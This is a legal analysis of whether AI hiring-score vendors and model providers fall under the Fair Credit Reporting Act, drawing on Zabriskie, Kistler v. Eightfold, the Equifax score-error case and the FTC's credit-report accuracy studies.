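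The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, issued two opinions in the appeal in one year. The January opinion, *Zabriskie v. Fed. Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n* (2019), overturned the verdict by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the person who uses a tool performs the act, not the tool's maker. It concluded that lenders did the assembling and evaluating because they entered or imported the information and decided when to run the program. The couple's lawyer had conceded that Google or Microsoft would not have been a consumer reporting agency if it had written the program, and the majority saw no reason to treat Fannie Mae differently.

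Judge Robert Lasnik dissented. Lenders reached the program through Fannie Mae's website or a connected system, the credit data travelled over Fannie Mae's network, and the licence described Fannie Mae as the lender's agent in obtaining the data. Lasnik compared the program to a laser measure. If a customer only points out a gap, and the company aims the laser, takes the reading and writes the report, the company has done the measuring. In his view, whether the Act would cover Google depended on whether Google or its customer was doing the work, and on whether the output mattered to Google.

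In October the Ninth Circuit replaced the January opinion. Fannie Mae still won, but the new opinion dropped the passage about tools. The majority assumed, without deciding, that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate information, but ruled that it did not intend to supply consumer reports, because it wanted only to tell lenders which loans it would buy. The Zabriskies had argued that purpose should be judged by results, since some lenders would inevitably use the findings to decide whether to lend at all. The court rejected this and required specific intent, as the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, had done earlier that year in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*.

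The Ninth Circuit therefore has no binding answer on who evaluates a person when software does the evaluating. In an earlier ruling on the same program, *McCalmont v. Fed. Nat'l Mortg. Ass'n* (2017), the court let a similar suit go ahead because it found it plausible, on the facts alleged, that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. That ruling is unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it.

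### Kistler v. Eightfold

Kistler and Bhaumik filed their complaint in a California state court on January 20, 2026, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court on March 2, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. It is now in the Northern District of California, which also decided Sweet's case against LinkedIn. The court must follow the Ninth Circuit's amended opinion but not the LinkedIn ruling. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April and filed its reply to the plaintiffs' opposition in July. No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December.

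The plaintiffs also sue under a similar California statute from 1975 and the state's unfair competition law. They have to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and ignored its duties as one. As the National Law Review points out, they do not have to prove that the software is biased, unlike the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Payment and regular practice should give them little trouble. They count more than 100 customers, among them Morgan Stanley, Starbucks and Chevron.

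The plaintiffs rely largely on Eightfold's own published statements to argue that it assembles information about applicants. In its marketing, Eightfold describes analysing data from outside sources such as job boards and résumé databases, and its privacy policy covers inferences about an applicant's behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The plaintiffs also say that Eightfold keeps an applicant's data after the first application and can use it to assess the same person for other jobs, or to assess other people.

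The plaintiffs also allege, "upon information and belief", that Eightfold gathered Kistler's social media profiles, location data and records of her internet and device activity. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they think are true but cannot yet prove.

To show that Eightfold evaluates information about consumers, the plaintiffs point to the Match Score and the ranked list. A prediction of how well someone will do in a job surely bears on that person's characteristics, and Eightfold sells the prediction to employers who are deciding whom to hire. If this is right, every score that reaches an employer is part of a consumer report, and Eightfold should have made each employer certify that it would follow the Act's rules on notice, permission and copies. Kistler says PayPal gave her neither the notice nor a copy.

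Eightfold answered in July that the Act (FCRA) regulates consumer reporting agencies whatever technology they use, but "does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information". In its April motion, according to MLex's summary, the company also argued that its software analyses information that applicants themselves provide. In its July brief, as summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it says that it compiles no dossiers from third-party sources and sells no reports. On this account, the employer is therefore evaluating its own applicants with a tool it has licensed.

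The phrase "internal use" does not settle whether the Act covers Eightfold. An employer that orders a criminal record check also uses the result internally, and the company that ran the check is still a consumer reporting agency because its customer is a third party. Eightfold needs to argue that the employer, not Eightfold, does the assembling and evaluating. The Ninth Circuit accepted this argument about tools in January 2019 and dropped it in October. A court could still adopt it, but without the January opinion as authority.

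TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), which sides with the defence, argues that the Act covers whoever operates the reporting function, not whoever builds the tool. That test may not favour Eightfold. Kistler's applications to PayPal went through an Eightfold web address. If Eightfold hosts the applications, runs the model and keeps the data for later use, it operates more of the reporting function than a company that sells a program and has no further role. Lasnik counted much the same facts against Fannie Mae.

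The parties also disagree about where the data come from. Eightfold told reporters that it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. It has also said that the platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Both statements may be compatible with much of the complaint. Someone who posts a career history on LinkedIn has shared it intentionally, though not necessarily with PayPal. "Our customers" could mean only the employer that is hiring or all of Eightfold's customers.

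At this stage, a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations if they are plausible, so Eightfold's denials matter little until the parties have exchanged evidence. If that evidence showed that Kistler's score drew only on her own application and PayPal's description of the job, the denials could matter a great deal, because Eightfold would look much more like a seller of software.

Purpose is probably the plaintiffs' strongest element. Fannie Mae won in October 2019 because it was a buyer announcing what it would buy. Eightfold, by contrast, produces scores so that other companies can decide whether to hire applicants like Kistler, and one of its patents is for predicting which candidates are "most likely to be hired and successful in a job". Eightfold could cite a passage in the October opinion where the court noted that Desktop Underwriter added no evaluation or new information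 about a borrower's creditworthiness. But it is hard to argue that a prediction of success at work adds nothing to a résumé.

### The guidance that the CFPB withdrew

In 2024 the CFPB directly addressed products of this kind in Circular 2024-06, which covers background dossiers and algorithmic scores for employment decisions. Kistler and Bhaumik quote two of the circular's arguments, each describing a different way a vendor can count as assembling or evaluating.

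Under one argument, the Act could cover a vendor whose scores use data from anywhere other than the employer that receives them, such as public sources or the vendor's other customers. Suppose a vendor scores Ann for a job at a bank. If it uses only the bank's records and Ann's application, this argument does not apply. If it adds what Ann once told a retailer that uses the same vendor, or what it found about her online, it has brought together information that the bank did not have. Credit bureaus do the same when they tell one lender how a borrower treated another lender.

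The other argument is that a vendor could qualify by collecting people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, even if it knows nothing about Ann beyond her application. This is a bolder reading, but the Act's wording leaves room for it. The definition refers to assembling information "on consumers" and does not specify that they must be the same people the company reports on.

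This reasoning would, however, apply broadly. Anyone who develops a credit score has to fit the formula to the records of past borrowers, so by the same reasoning FICO would seem to assemble information too. That is hard to reconcile with the FTC staff's view of software sellers. The Act's other duties are also hard to apply to training data. For instance, it is unclear what file a vendor would show someone whose career was one of a billion examples. Eightfold describes its accumulated data as "aggregated, anonymized".

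The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act, and the circular had never bound the courts. Judges who agree with a regulator's reading can cite it in support, as the Ninth Circuit did with the FTC staff's advice. Kistler and Bhaumik can still make both arguments, but can no longer present them as the regulator's current position.

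### A provider that only answers requests

Suppose a vendor builds its product on another company's foundation model. When Ann applies for a job, the vendor's software sends her résumé and the job description to the model's provider through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model returns a rating and a paragraph of reasons, and the vendor passes these to the employer. The provider keeps no profile of Ann and adds no information about her.

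| Element | Credit bureau | FICO, supplying a formula | Eightfold, as the plaintiffs describe it | Provider, answering API calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regularly assembles or evaluates information on people | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Unsettled |
| Has the purpose of supplying consumer reports | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | Probably not |
| Output bears on a person and helps decide eligibility | Yes | Yes, once a bureau runs the formula | Yes | Yes, once the vendor passes it on |

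The vendor sends the provider all the information it uses about Ann, so the provider does not assemble any itself. The provider's training data may include web pages about millions of people, perhaps including Ann. But the CFPB's argument about training applied to algorithms that score workers for employers, and a provider trains a general-purpose model to do many other things.

It is harder to say whether the provider evaluates Ann. FICO doesn't need to see a borrower's record, because the bureaus run its formula themselves. The provider's model, however, runs on the provider's own computers, which receive Ann's résumé and return a judgement of it. That looks a good deal like aiming the laser under Lasnik's test, though under the reasoning of January 2019 the vendor is using a tool. The FTC staff assumed that a software seller has no further connection with the information, which would fit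 a provider that lets vendors download its model and run it themselves better than one that answers API calls.

The provider's best defence is that supplying consumer reports is not its purpose. It may know that some customers use its service to screen job applicants, but the Zabriskies argued that an inevitable use amounts to a purpose, and they lost. Under the October opinion, a plaintiff would have to show that the provider intends to supply consumer reports, and a company that sells the same service for writing emails and debugging code can plausibly deny that. The vendor in this example could still be a consumer reporting agency, and would then owe the Act's duties for a judgement made by another company's model.

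The provider's position would weaken most if it sold a screening product under its own name. If it sold employers a "candidate ranker", it would be producing evaluations for use in hiring, which is much the same purpose as Eightfold's. A disclaimer in the terms of service would probably not protect it. The FTC warned companies in the title of a 2013 post about background-screening apps that just saying they were not consumer reporting agencies "isn't enough". Terms that forbid customers to screen applicants, and that the provider enforces, would be better evidence of its intent.

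Many models can also search the web, and one that looks Ann up and adds what it finds to her résumé is bringing together information that the vendor never sent. A court would still have to decide whether the provider or the vendor had done the assembling, since the vendor may have switched the search on. The provider would also look more like an assembler if it stored what it learned about Ann from one vendor and used it to answer another. Storage alone might not be enough, since in January 2019 the majority did not think that keeping backup copies of the program's case files made Fannie Mae an assembler.

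An employer can also skip the vendor by having its own staff write the instructions and send résumés straight to the provider's API. The employer is then evaluating its own applicants and not supplying the results to anyone else, and the provider has the same defence as before. Under present law, the process would probably involve no consumer reporting agency. If a thousand employers did this with the same model, an applicant it marked down at all of them would have no report to request or file to dispute.

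## The duty to assure maximum possible accuracy

A company that counts as a consumer reporting agency must take care over accuracy even before anyone complains. Section 1681e(b) of the Act (*Compliance procedures*) requires an agency that prepares a consumer report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. Congress has amended the surrounding provisions several times since 1970 but has not changed that sentence. Courts know how to apply it to a recorded fact, but how it applies to a score is much less settled.

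### What a plaintiff has to prove

Maximum possible accuracy is the goal, but what an agency owes is reasonable procedures for reaching it. An agency with sensible checks can therefore report something false without breaking the law, if the mistake got through anyway. Someone who sues has to prove four things, according to the federal judge Wigenton (2021), in *Hafez v. Equifax Information Services, LLC*:

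- the report contained inaccurate information;
- the agency's failure to follow reasonable procedures led to the inaccuracy;
- the person suffered an injury;
- the inaccurate information caused that injury.

A person whose report is correct usually has no claim, however careless the agency was. Regulators can address procedures more directly. For example, the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax lists the company's failure to oversee the supplier of its bankruptcy records as a breach of section 1681e(b).

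### False, misleading and disputed entries

Courts treat an entry as inaccurate if it is plainly wrong or so misleading that it is likely to hurt the person, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Virginia Federal District Court Confirms FCRA Doesn't Reach Legal Disputes* (2026). The injured borrower in Proxmire's 1969 speech would probably have a good argument today that his report was misleading, because it left out the lender's agreement to wait.

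Plaintiffs do worse when the disagreement is about the law. In *Harvey v. USAA Federal Savings Bank* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, a borrower sued a bank that kept reporting his car loan although, he said, the car was never delivered. He sued the bank as a furnisher, which involves the same test of inaccuracy. The court dismissed those claims because whether he still owed the money was a legal question about the loan. In *Mader v. Experian Info. Sols. Inc* (Nathan, 2023), the Second Circuit rejected a claim that Experian should have stopped reporting a student loan after the borrower's bankruptcy. Whether the bankruptcy had cancelled the loan depended on a disputed point of bankruptcy law, which a credit bureau is in no position to decide.

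The line between factual and legal errors is in dispute. Ms. Sessa leased a car, and TransUnion reported the car's value at the end of the lease as a large final payment she owed. A trial judge ruled for TransUnion. On appeal, her lawyers, Gupta Wessler (2022), argued that nothing in the Act limits the duty to factual errors, and that the entry was wrong by any standard. The Second Circuit revived her case in July 2023. It asked whether someone could objectively and readily verify the error, rather than excluding every error that involved a legal question.

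That test can also exclude purely factual disputes. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a man who disputed a debt that named him as a buyer instead of a co-signer. He sent the bureaus a driver's license with his real signature, a handwriting expert's report and a sworn statement from the friend involved. The bureaus removed the debt, then put it back when the dealer and the finance company confirmed the transaction. The court dismissed his accuracy claim because the bureaus could not readily verify who was right. If a court can find a signature too hard to verify, it may well find a label such as "introvert" too hard to verify as well. An applicant could more easily challenge a profile that listed the wrong degree.

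The plaintiff also has to sue the company whose information was wrong. Brennan (2024), in an opinion for the Seventh Circuit, recounts that a bank refused Tamara Frazier a mortgage after reading a report from CreditLink, which had merged data from all three bureaus. She sued Equifax over late payments and lost, because the court found that Equifax's data were not inaccurate. An applicant scored by a vendor that uses another company's model could have similar trouble finding out whose output was wrong.

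### Court records used in hiring

Congress set a stricter rule for public records that are likely to hurt someone's chances of getting a job. Under section 1681k, in the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* (2024), an agency that compiles such records and reports them to employers must either notify the person when it reports the record, and name the employer receiving it, or maintain "strict procedures" to ensure that the record is complete and up to date. An arrest, conviction or lawsuit counts as up to date if the agency reports its current status in the public record. If a court dismissed a charge in June, a July report that mentions the March arrest but not the dismissal is not up to date.

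Consumer Attorneys' *The FCRA's 'Complete and Up to Date' Standard Under § 1681k(a)(2)* argues that "strict" must demand more than "reasonable". The firm represents plaintiffs, but the statute's wording supports its reading. The statute's weak point is that an agency can send the applicant a notice instead of meeting the strict standard. The notice goes out at the same time as the report, so the employer may already have read the record when the applicant hears of it.

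Vendors of AI screening could also avoid the rule. Section 1681k applies to an agency that "compiles and reports" items from public records. Suppose a vendor's model lowers an applicant's score because of an out-of-date arrest record, and the vendor gives the employer only the score. The vendor could argue that it has not reported an item from public records, even though the arrest hurt the applicant's chances just as much.

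### When a score is wrong

A clerk can look up the current status of a criminal charge but not the correct value of a prediction, and a single outcome seldom shows whether the prediction was correct. The Federal Reserve told Congress in 2007 that even the best-rated loans may default and the worst-rated may be repaid, because scoring only separates loans more likely to be repaid from loans less likely to be.

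At least four different things can make a score accurate or inaccurate:

- Inputs: are the facts that go into the score true, and about the right person?
- Calculation: did the software apply the formula as its designers intended?
- Calibration: of all the people given a 5% risk, do about 5% default?
- Validity: does the score predict what the deployer is using it to decide?

Section 1681e(b) ordinarily concerns inputs, and courts have said less about the rest. Alia Hafez, the plaintiff in Wigenton's case, said that her credit score fell by 97 points in 2020 after her loan servicer wrongly reported her student loans as in forbearance. Congress had suspended payments on such loans during the pandemic. The servicer withdrew the remark, but Hafez said that the VantageScore algorithm still counted the suspended payments against her and that an apartment complex turned her down. Wigenton dismissed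 the case because Hafez had not shown that any report was inaccurate, but allowed her to amend her complaint. In a footnote, Wigenton told her to consider whether a lower score alone could be both the inaccuracy and the injury. Wigenton also dismissed the claim against the company VantageScore because Hafez had alleged little more than that it devised the algorithm. FICO is in much the same position when it only supplies a formula.

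### The Equifax coding error

The best test so far of whether section 1681e(b) covers scores came from a calculation error. On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that ran scoring models. Before a model computes a score, software turns the credit file into "attributes", such as whether someone has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Some attributes depend on the date. The CFPB found that after the change, the server calculated some of these from a fixed date instead of the current one. If a borrower was last late 24 months ago, and the fixed date was six months in the past, the late payment would look only 18 months old and could lower the score more.

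The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. The error lasted until April 8, according to the CFPB and the later class settlement, although Equifax (2022) gave the end date as April 6. In some cases Equifax also sold incorrect attributes, so lenders that computed their own scores could get wrong results from a sound formula. *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans* (Singhal, 2022) summarises press reports that the wrong scores went to JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally, among others.

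About 4 million people had a wrong score or attribute. Most of the changes were probably small. One big bank learned that 18% of its applicants had wrong scores, by an average of 8 points, according to a letter from senators that Senator Warren's office published in August 2022. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more, and that only a small number may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB later counted only decreases, and found that more than 600,000 people lost at least 10 points and 139,000 lost at least 25. Some of the people in Equifax's count may therefore have gained from the error.

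Lenders began to hear of the problem in May 2022, but the senators complained that Equifax had not told the people affected. In August Equifax advised anyone who thought the error had influenced a decision to contact the lender, but few borrowers could have known they had a reason to. Equifax said that the information in credit reports was unaffected, so checking a report would not have revealed the error, and disputing an entry would not have fixed it. The Act's provision on file disclosure does not require an agency to include scores or other predictions when someone asks to see their file.

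Equifax offered to repay lenders that gave borrowers the interest rate they should have had. Dozens of lenders and insurers accepted, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Pennsylvania settled with the company for $485,000 in March 2024, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pa. AG settles lawsuit with credit reporting agency Equifax for inaccurate reports* (2024). New York settled for $725,000 in January 2025, on behalf of about 76,000 residents whose scores had fallen. Equifax also agreed to tighten its rules for changing code and to improve training, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025).

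The CFPB issued its order three days after New York published its settlement. The agency found that Equifax had breached section 1681e(b) by failing to follow adequate procedures when it updated the code. The $15 million penalty also covered the company's handling of disputes (CFPB, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

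Borrowers had meanwhile sued in Georgia. Equifax asked the court to dismiss the case in February 2023, arguing that the glitch was a simple mistake and that section 1681e(b) does not apply to credit scores. Judge Leigh Martin May let the claim of a wilful violation go ahead that September. *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*, by Maatman, Riley and McCormack, says she pointed out that the rulings Equifax relied on were about correctly reported scores that someone considered misleading, whereas here the scores themselves were wrong. She also thought that Equifax's plan to replace its old technology suggested the company knew the technology was out of date.

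In August 2026, before any verdict, the two sides signed a *Class Settlement Agreement* for $100 million, and Judge May gave it preliminary approval on August 17. Class counsel call it the largest class settlement ever under the Act, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Before legal fees, it comes to $25 for each of the 4 million people, though those who file claims will get more if others don't. The final hearing is on January 22, 2027, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026). Equifax denies wrongdoing. Because it settled, the case will probably produce no final ruling on whether section 1681e(b) covers scores.

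The borrowers had an unusual advantage because correct scores existed for comparison. In 2022 Equifax reran its calculations without the error, and the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses that analysis to define the class. Nobody had to prove that any particular borrower would have repaid a loan. An AI vendor could rerun its scores after a coding error only if it had kept each applicant's inputs and the exact version of the model. Even then, a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the rerun might produce a range of scores instead of one correct figure.

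### A calibrated score that misjudges people

Rerunning the software does not help someone whose score came from true facts and a working formula. Imagine 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 100 would default. A score puts 800 of them at a 5% risk and the other 200 at 30%. It is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 800 and 60 of the 200 would default. A lender rejects everyone with an estimated risk above 20%.

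| Predicted risk | Applicants | Would default | Would repay | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 760 | Accept |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 | Reject |

The lender turns away 140 people who would have repaid, 70% of those it rejects. If ten lenders use this score with the same cut-off, all ten turn away the same 140 people. None of the 140 can point to a false statement in the score, because 30% was the right figure for the group.

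Calibration is also easy to achieve with a useless score. A score that gave all 1,000 applicants a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated, since 100 of them would default, but the lender could not use it to choose among them.

Now suppose a second score uses more information and splits the 200 rejected applicants into two halves, one with a 10% risk of default and the other with 50%. It is calibrated too, because 10 people in the first half would default and 50 in the second. Ann is in the 10% half, so her risk is 30% under the first score and 10% under the second. Each figure is correct for the group that score puts her in. But she is rejected under the first score and gets a loan under the second, as do the other 99 people in her half, 90 of whom would repay.

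The wording leaves Ann some room to argue that an agency did not assure "maximum possible accuracy" if it could have used the better score. But she would first have to persuade a court that 30% was inaccurate. The case law on misleading entries offers little help, because it is about facts that an agency left out or described badly. Her argument would also make almost every score unlawful as soon as someone built a better one, unless the court read "reasonable procedures" to allow for the cost and newness of the better method.

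### The Regulation B standard

The nearest thing to a legal test for the quality of a score is in a different law. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. It defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022), such a system has to meet four criteria:

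- Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed so that it keeps its predictive power.

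The definition exists to settle when a lender may use age as a predictive factor, not to impose a general duty of accuracy. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a system that fails the test counts as "judgmental", and the lender may still use it but may consider age only in a much more limited way. An applicant such as Ann could not sue merely because a lender's system was statistically poor.

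The test is still a useful model because it measures how the system performs across many people, rather than whether one prediction came true. The CFPB suggests that a lender can revalidate a score by calculating the delinquency rate for each range of scores. In the example, the lender would check that about 40 of its 800 borrowers had defaulted. It could not check the 30% group, because it lent to nobody in it. Employers have the same problem, since they never see how the people they rejected would have done in the job.

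Periodic revalidation probably wouldn't have caught the Equifax error either. The server ran the faulty code for only three weeks and, according to press reports, changed about 12% of scores. Delinquencies take months to appear, and a small, brief shift could easily go unnoticed among them. Catching that kind of mistake takes testing the software before and after each change, which is closer to what New York required.

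Regulation B doesn't apply to hiring, but some hiring software might not meet its first criterion if it did. Pymetrics compared current employees with random people, rather than comparing applicants who went on to do well with applicants who did badly. Eightfold's training on past pairings with known outcomes sounds closer to the criterion. But if the outcome is that an employer hired someone, the model may learn to predict what recruiters used to like, and even a perfectly calibrated prediction of that would be little evidence of who is good at the job.

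The regulation also covers shared evaluators. A lender may use a system that another company built, or one based on data from many lenders, but it has to validate the system on its own data once it has enough. A system that fails this validation is no longer sound "for that creditor", even if it works well for everyone else. An equivalent rule for hiring would require PayPal to show that a Match Score predicted success at PayPal, regardless of how well it predicted success at Microsoft.

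A large bank can do this because it makes thousands of similar loans. An employer that hires five product managers a year, or a landlord with 20 apartments, will never have enough outcomes to tell a good score from a bad one. The vendor has data from all its customers, but pooling the data can hide the fact that a score works badly for one of them, as it hid racial gaps at particular positions in the pymetrics figures.

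## How often credit reports are wrong

Credit bureaus have had to aim for maximum possible accuracy since 1970, but for more than 30 years nobody had a reliable measure of how accurate their reports were. In 2003 Congress told the FTC to find out. The FTC's main study, dated December 2012, is probably still the best measurement of errors in a shared evaluator's records, and most of its steps have a counterpart for AI screening software.

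### Estimates from 0.24% to 79%

The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) reviews earlier estimates, which varied widely and measured quite different things. In 1992 the bureaus' trade association commissioned a study of people whom lenders had turned down. Only 8% of them had asked for their credit report, and 3% of those got the decision reversed, or 0.24% of everyone turned down. This figure misses any errors affecting people who never looked at their reports. The consumer group U.S. PIRG asked people to check their own reports and found mistakes in 79% of them, but that count includes mistakes that could not affect a loan.

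In July 2003 the Senate banking committee asked how common errors in credit reports were. Hillman (2003), in *Consumer Credit*, replied for Congress's audit office, the GAO, that there was too little information for a comprehensive assessment, and that the published studies and the industry strongly disagreed. Section 319 of that year's amendments therefore ordered the FTC to study the accuracy and completeness of consumer reports for 11 years. Advocates at Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, welcomed the idea but complained that the bill didn't ensure that the FTC could get the data it needed from the bureaus.

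### What the pilots taught

The FTC first ran two small pilots of its method. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2006) describes the first, in which 30 people reviewed their credit reports by phone with an expert. Seven said they would dispute an error, but only two did. This was a serious problem for the design, because the FTC planned to use the bureaus' responses to disputes to separate real errors from mistaken complaints.

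For the second pilot, the research team wrote the dispute letters itself and paid the postage. At least 12 of the 15 people who had found a potentially serious error sent their letters, according to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2008).

Both pilots attracted too many people with good credit. In the second, 5 of the 10 people with scores under 610 alleged a serious error, compared with 4 of the 27 who scored between 690 and 749. A sample with too few low scorers would therefore make credit reports look more accurate than they are.

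The FTC found no affordable solution to two other problems. It could not count items missing from a report, such as a loan repaid on time, because lenders do not have to report anything. It also could not rely on disputes to establish the truth, because borrowers and lenders sometimes contradict each other, and the FTC thought investigating every such case itself would be enormously difficult and expensive.

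### How the 2012 study worked

The three bureaus gave the FTC a random sample of 200,100 people, identified by study numbers instead of names. The FTC trimmed the list so that each bureau's share matched the size of its database, and sorted the people into 25 bands by credit score. It sent invitations in ten waves, adjusting the mix as it went so that the participants would match the national spread of scores. People with below-average scores got more of the invitations and were offered $75 to take part, while the others were offered $25. The FTC invited 28,549 people and ended up with 1,001 usable participants. The response rate was 3.9%.

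Because so few people agreed to take part, those who did may have been unusual. People who already suspected an error had more reason to join, which would raise the measured error rate. But participants were also younger and better educated than the population, which the FTC thought would lower it. The FTC used bureau data to compare participants with people who had ignored the invitation, and found the two groups similar on most factors that affect a credit score.

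Each participant got reports from all three bureaus and went through them by phone with a trained researcher, who cleared up misunderstandings, such as an unfamiliar company name that turned out to belong to a lender the participant knew. An alleged error counted as "potentially material" if it concerned something that goes into a credit score, such as a late payment, a balance, a debt in collection or an account that belonged to someone else. A misspelt address did not count.

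The researchers then prepared a letter to each bureau concerned, stating what was wrong and what the entry should say, and the participant signed and mailed it. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed.

To measure how much errors had affected a participant's score, FICO saved a copy of the original report, called a "frozen file". Its analysts updated only the disputed items that the bureau had changed, then ran the scoring model again. Any difference between the two scores therefore came from the corrections. A score from a new report could also have reflected other changes, such as the participant paying off a credit card.

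### From 26% to 5%

| Outcome | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over a potentially material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| Bureau changed at least one disputed item | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score rose into a better bracket for car loans | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

For over half of the 129 people, the largest score change was less than 20 points, though 27 people had at least one score rise by more than 50 points. Even a small difference can be expensive if it puts a borrower in a tier with a higher interest rate. In May 2012, FICO's figures for interest on a five-year car loan ranged from about 3.7% for people who scored 720 or more to about 17.3% for those below 590.

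The rates per person are higher than the rates per report because someone with one bad report out of three counts as a person with an error. The gap depends on how often the same people have errors at several bureaus. The bureaus corrected 13.4% of reports. If errors at the three bureaus were independent, about 35% of people would have had at least one corrected report (1 − 0.866³). If every error appeared at all three, the figure would be 13.4%. The actual figure was 20.6%, which is closer to full overlap than to independence. Those people had an average of nearly two corrected reports each.

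So a borrower who goes to a lender that uses a different bureau may well have an error in that bureau's file too. One reason is that most large lenders send their data to all three bureaus. Another is that some people have far more accounts and debts in their files than others, and so more places for errors.

All these figures count changes bureaus made, which are not quite the same as errors. A bureau has to delete or change an item that the furnisher fails to confirm in time, even if the item is true. A furnisher can also confirm an item that is false. When participants disputed the same item at all three bureaus, the bureaus reached different results 30.5% of the time, so at least some of those results were probably wrong. If every complaint had been justified and every bureau had made the requested change, 11.6% of reports would have gained points instead of 6.6%.

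Errors in people's favour hardly appear in the results. Participants had little reason to dispute an entry that made them look better, and only 16 reports lost points.

### The people whose disputes failed

The FTC published a follow-up in January 2015 on the 179 participants whose disputes had not led to all the changes they wanted. It interviewed 121 of them. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, but 84 still thought at least one item was wrong. Of those 84, 42 planned to give up, 38 planned to continue, and four were undecided.

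People who gave up may still have thought the bureau was wrong. Their most common reason was that the item was unimportant or that they had lost interest, and others said they had no time, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015). Of the 121 people, 49 said they had never received a notice of the result, although the FTC acknowledged that some might have forgotten it or thrown it away as junk mail. Successful corrections usually lasted. When the researchers rechecked 202 people's reports a year later, only two people had a deleted negative item reappear.

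These 84 people are about 8% of the original sample. Some of them are already counted in the 21% because they had another item corrected, so the two percentages can't simply be added. But if many of the 84 were right, the true share of people with an error could be higher than 21%.

### How one study produced headlines of 5% and 20%

A 2011 study by the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a research group, found lower rates than the FTC did. The bureaus' trade association paid for the study, in which 2,338 participants examined 3,876 reports. The rate of score increases was 3.1%, compared with the FTC's 6.6%, and 0.5% of reports moved into a better bracket, compared with 2.2%.

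PERC's method was similar, but it recruited from a market research company's panel, and its sample had too many people with high scores. Participants also had only written instructions for finding errors and had to file their own disputes. Many never did, as in the FTC's first pilot. Participants disputed material items on 5.4% of reports, compared with 19.3% in the FTC study.

In reply, *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) calculated that PERC's 3.1% would have risen to 6.4%, almost the same as the FTC's figure, if the people who found errors but did not dispute them had been as successful as those who did. That adjustment is probably too generous. Of the participants who did not plan to dispute an error, 61% told PERC that it was too minor or that they were not sure it was an error. Those disputes would have been less likely to succeed or to change a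 score.

Most of the public confusion came from people quoting different figures from the same results. The FTC's press release opened with the 5% of people whose errors could make loans or insurance more expensive, then gave the one in five who had at least one error corrected. An industry press release on PR Newswire was headlined *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. Someone who wanted the most reassuring figure could take the 2.2% of reports that moved into a better bracket and call the other 97.8% accurate. Turner and colleagues found a headline claiming that 5% of credit reports contained costly errors, when the 5% referred to people.

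The 21% figure is the better guide to how often the records are wrong, but 5% better indicates how many people an error could cost money. Consumer Reports' *Errors and Gotchas* (2014) put that 5% at about 10 million people. Whether they paid more depended on how lenders used the reports. While 4.1% of participants had a score that changed by at least 30 points at one bureau, only 1.6% had an average change that large across all three. A lender that looked at all three scores would have done less harm than one that happened to buy only the report with the error.

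### Who bears the errors

In the 2012 study, corrections changed the scores of about 22% of Black participants and 11% of white participants. The difference between white and non-white participants remained after the FTC's economists accounted for credit score, age, education and income. They suggested that the contents of the files might explain it. Non-white participants averaged 2.57 debts in collection, compared with 0.72 for white participants, and such debts are a common source of errors. Older people were also more likely to have an error that changed their score, perhaps because they had more accounts. The economists warned that the sample was small and that they had not designed the study to compare groups.

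People with low scores had more corrected errors, but people with fairly good credit often lost more points to each error. Among reports whose score changed, those that started between 720 and 779 changed the most, by an average of 32 points. A single false late payment probably lowers a score more when the rest of the record is clean.

### Later counts

The 2015 report was the last that Congress had ordered, and nobody appears to have repeated the FTC's design on a national scale since. Later surveys have found errors in many reports, but their methods are much weaker. In 2021 Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their reports, and more than a third found a mistake. According to NAR, the US estate agents' association, 29% of the more than 5,800 participants found errors in their personal details and 11% found errors in their account information.

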